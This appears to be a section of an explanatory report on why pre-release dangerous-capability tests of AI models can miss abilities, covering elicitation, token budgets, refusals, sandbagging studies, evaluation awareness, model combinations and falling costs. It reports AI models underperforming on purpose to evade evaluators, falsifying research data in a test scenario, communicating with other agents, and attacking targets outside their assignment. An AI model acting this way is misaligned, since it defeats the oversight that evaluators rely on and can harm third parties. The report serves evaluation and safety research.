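$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.41}{0.2 \times 0.41 + 0.8} \approx 9\%$$

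The clean result has roughly halved the risk but has not come close to ruling it out. Making one premise certain would lower the risk only to about 8%.

### Skills the tests leave out

Developers choose their tests by imagining how a model might cause harm, so they can miss routes to harm that nobody imagined. They also rarely test every step of a known route. For example, OpenAI lists creative ideation and the design of new pathogens among the main obstacles to creating a new biological threat, but its four evaluations concentrate on design.

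The best reply is that testers don't need to cover every step. If every route to a weapon includes a step the model can't do, its skill at the other steps matters much less. That argument holds only if nobody else can do that step. OpenAI's Critical level includes helping an expert, who may already have the skill the model lacks.

A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the skill in question. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A dashboard that recorded only "not solved" would have implied that the model lacked a skill the test had hardly measured. A newer version of the model later completed both of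 AISI's simulated networks.

Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking exercises, which take a person up to 12 hours. AISI therefore could not tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer tasks.

### How elicitation raises performance

A model's score depends on more than its weights. If testers give an exploit-writing model a debugger, it can find and correct errors in its code. Scaffolding can keep notes, divide the job into steps and send the model back when it gets stuck. Extra inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works, allows longer reasoning and more attempts. None of these methods changes the weights. Fine-tuning does, but it is so much cheaper than the original training that many more people can afford it.

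Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made early estimates of these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these by calculating a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

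Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Tool use was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Asking a model to think step by step was worth more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks and needed no training. Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

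If effective scale grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a fivefold gain equals about nine months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16 months. A single technique could therefore have used up most of the sixfold buffer that Anthropic adopted in the same year.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments on much weaker models and had little confidence in any single estimate. Before release, developers now also train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a test of a new model already includes much of the gain from these techniques. More recent work has focused on inference compute.

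### What larger token budgets reveal

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. Until late 2025 this made little difference in hacking tests, because most models stopped making progress long before they reached the limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports tests with higher limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising AISI's limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed them to solve about another 8% of its tasks.

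Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the capability threshold were 40%, the model would reach it at this rate with about 180 million tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford the larger budget.

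The effect on time horizons is even larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% horizon of the best models on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. This sevenfold increase is far more than the 25% that the earlier buffer example allowed for better elicitation. Apparent progress over the past year's models was also faster, with a trend about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, as AISI had estimated earlier, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one.

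Small token budgets cut off long tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 3 million tokens each would all have failed despite using 30 million in total. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so under a 50-million-token limit at least half of its 12 successes would have counted as failures.

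Results in other subjects are more mixed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When a model's working memory filled up, the model wrote a summary and continued. Models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs the software showed whether each answer was right.

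| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
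| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right and 9 when it didn't. A hacker can get this kind of feedback by running an exploit and seeing whether it works, but someone trying to develop a biological weapon may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result. Tests that combine a generous budget with feedback therefore seem more realistic for cyber attacks than for biological ones.

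The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, found that extra inference compute brings diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off. According to its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference compute. A weak model therefore can't close every gap with a stronger one by thinking for longer. A tester who raises the inference budget until the score stops rising has a good response to critics who say the test failed to draw out the model's full abilities.

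Testers often stop too early to tell whether a model's score has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues had results for ten models on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. They treat a curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in budget would add less than one percentage point (0.3 points per doubling). Even a flat curve describes only one way of using the model. On HealthBench, a larger budget added almost nothing, but allowing several submissions and counting the best one raised the share of good answers by 14 points. A user who can't tell which answer is best would not get all of that gain.

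### Did the model try?

Refusals are the simplest way for an ability to stay hidden. OpenAI's biological tests include 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.3%. Counting its 16 refusals and evasive answers as successes raises the score to 90%. Even if Astra had answered those 16 questions only as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored 86%, so the unadjusted score alone would have hidden that it crossed the threshold.

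Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, is harder to see than refusal because it can look exactly like inability. A model might sandbag to avoid restrictions, or because someone trained it to fool evaluators. Poor training could also hide an ability by accident, for example if a developer tried to remove a dangerous skill but only suppressed it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which raised their scores by at least 10 percentage points and so proved that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse investigators. A second team had to work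 out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had trained them.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly, the same number as if they had flagged every model.

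Training worked much better for recovering the hidden ability. A single correct example of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. That hardly matters for a capability threshold, because one example is unlikely to teach a model the skill. If one example lifts a model's score from 40% to 70%, the model was probably capable of 70% all along, whether it had been sandbagging or had misunderstood the task.

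This is the best available reply to the worry about sandbagging, but it has weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password may be easier to overcome than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals. Training on tasks other than those where the model was underperforming did not work. Testers therefore need a correct example of the dangerous task itself, which may not exist for abilities beyond those of human experts. The study's results also come from a single investigating team and tests with clear right answers.

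According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being detected. This does not show that Astra would underperform unprompted, but it means that a lack of sandbagging alerts is weak evidence that a model performed as well as it could.

A model can underperform only in tests if it can recognise them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. Testers usually measure it by looking for signs in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's test runs at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 had shown them in 27.7% of runs at the very high setting.

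Evaluation awareness can affect results in either direction, and it is not in itself sandbagging. A model may behave better because it treats the task as graded, or take more risks because it treats the situation as unreal. It can also incorrectly classify a session as a test. Graders found signs of evaluation awareness in 0.76% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI used to simulate deployment.

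In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had suspected a test in half of its runs and always behaved well when it did, all 17 cases would have come from the other 5,000 runs. That rate, 0.34%, is still about a hundredth of Sol's, so suspicions that a model writes down are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Unwritten suspicions might explain it, but nobody can count them. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

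### What users can build

Evaluators often test one model with one set of tools. Users can combine several. Take an attack with two stages, and suppose that each model's success at one stage does not depend on the other:

| | Finds the flaw | Writes the exploit | Completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| A, then B | 90% | 80% | 72% |

With an alert threshold of 50%, neither model would trigger an alert, but anyone with access to both could complete the attack most of the time. The two developers may be competitors who never share their detailed results. Specialised software can fill a gap in a model's abilities in the same way.

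Groups of agents are even harder to evaluate. OpenAI has begun to test whether its agents make unwanted contact with others. During difficult hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about the presence of other agents in 43% of a sample of runs, and Astra considered similar possibilities in under 4%. These tests measure how agents tend to behave, not what a cooperating group could achieve. They also exclude communication between agents that work for the same user in the same software. OpenAI's staff had already noticed such communication in internal testing.

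Developers can reply that their tests usually make tasks easier for the model than real life does, because testers switch off safeguards, provide expert-built scaffolding and often leave out human defenders, as AISI did in Zero Energy. This reply is good when the user is an ordinary customer of a well-protected service, but weak when the user is a government or criminal group that can spend more than the testers, or anyone with their own copy of the weights.

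### What changes after the test

A provider may update a model without announcing it, as the previous section explained. A clean result can also become outdated when the model stays the same, because people find better methods and the price of using AI falls.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

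The fall is fastest just after AI reaches a level of performance. Roodman and Bye estimate it at 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. This is bad for defenders because the most worrying abilities tend to be the newest.

At $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy, $1,000 buys about six runs. Imagine a harder network on which each run costs the same and has a 2% chance of success. A year later, the same $1,000 would buy:

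| Fall in cost over the year | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11% |
| 5-fold | 30 | 45% |
| 10-fold | 60 | 70% |
| 13-fold | 77 | 79% |
| 75-fold | 446 | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the runs are independent. Extra runs will help less if they all fail for the same reason. The cost of hacking also may not fall as fast as the cost of answering science questions, although the one available comparison suggests that it does. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy cost 61% less than that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. That drop is close to Roodman and Bye's early rate of 66% a quarter.

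Most of the saving comes from newer models that do the same work for less, so the price of an old model may hardly change. Its developer could retest it every month and see no difference while attackers moved to a cheaper rival. A test meant to remain valid for a year should therefore allow for the price a year from now. If a realistic attacker could spend $1,000 today, the test budget should be about $13,000.

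### Copies outside the provider's view

AISI thinks open-weight models may match the two Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Such models may need expensive hardware at first. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card in 2025 were a year or less behind the frontier. At that pace, someone could run a model with Astra's general abilities at home by about September 2027. Epoch measured general knowledge and reasoning, so matching Astra's hacking ability at home could take longer.

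People who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it to stop refusing, and the developer gets no telemetry from their copies. But outsiders can keep testing the original weights, which they can't do with a closed model, so the main things left unmonitored are what people do with their copies and what they add to them.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its refusals and give it any tools, and the provider's logs will cover only the legitimate copies. Outsiders can't test the model because they don't have the weights. If the provider knows about the theft, it can still test the original and estimate what the thief could do with the stolen copy.

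### What testers can detect, and when

The table classifies these gaps by when someone could discover the hidden ability. "Detectable" means that a suitable test could reveal the ability before release. "Late" means that people will probably discover it only after it is available to use. "Undetectable" means that no current method reliably reveals it before it causes harm.

| Case | Class | What helps most |
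|---|---|---|
| The model refuses the task, or runs out of tokens | Detectable | Versions with fewer refusals; larger budgets |
| The model sandbags on a task that people can demonstrate | Detectable | Fine-tuning on a correct example |
| Better scaffolding or lower prices bring out an ability | Late | Retesting old models |
| Nobody thought to test the skill | Late | Outside testers; incident reports |
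| Several models or agents succeed together | Late | Outside testers with access to all of them |
| Someone improves an open-weight model and publishes the result | Late | Retesting public versions |
| The model sandbags on a task that nobody can demonstrate | Undetectable | No reliable method |
| Someone secretly improves a private or stolen copy | Undetectable | Incident reports, after the harm |

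A case can change class as testing improves. A combination of two models becomes detectable before release once somebody tests for it, and a better method of detecting sandbagging would move sandbagging up the table.

Retesting old models is the cheapest remedy to organise. Running AISI's 71 narrow hacking tasks five times each, at an average of $10 per attempt, costs about $3,600 per model, so testing ten models every quarter would cost around $140,000 a year. Retesting would find gains from better scaffolding and larger budgets. It could also find abilities that newer models lack, because AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. But it would repeat any mistake in the choice of tasks.

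Fine-tuning on correct examples addresses both sandbagging and ordinary poor elicitation. For a closed model, only the provider can do this or let someone else do it. Outside testers often get too little access and time for it. They are most useful for thinking of skills and combinations that the developer overlooked, which takes longer than the three days Apollo had with Astra.

Incident reports are the slowest remedy, and like usage logs, they include only what somebody tried and somebody else noticed. But they can alert testers to risks they did not know to look for. After AI models attacked real open-source projects through the software supply chain, AISI simulated the same situation and tested Astra in it before release. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled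 it out.
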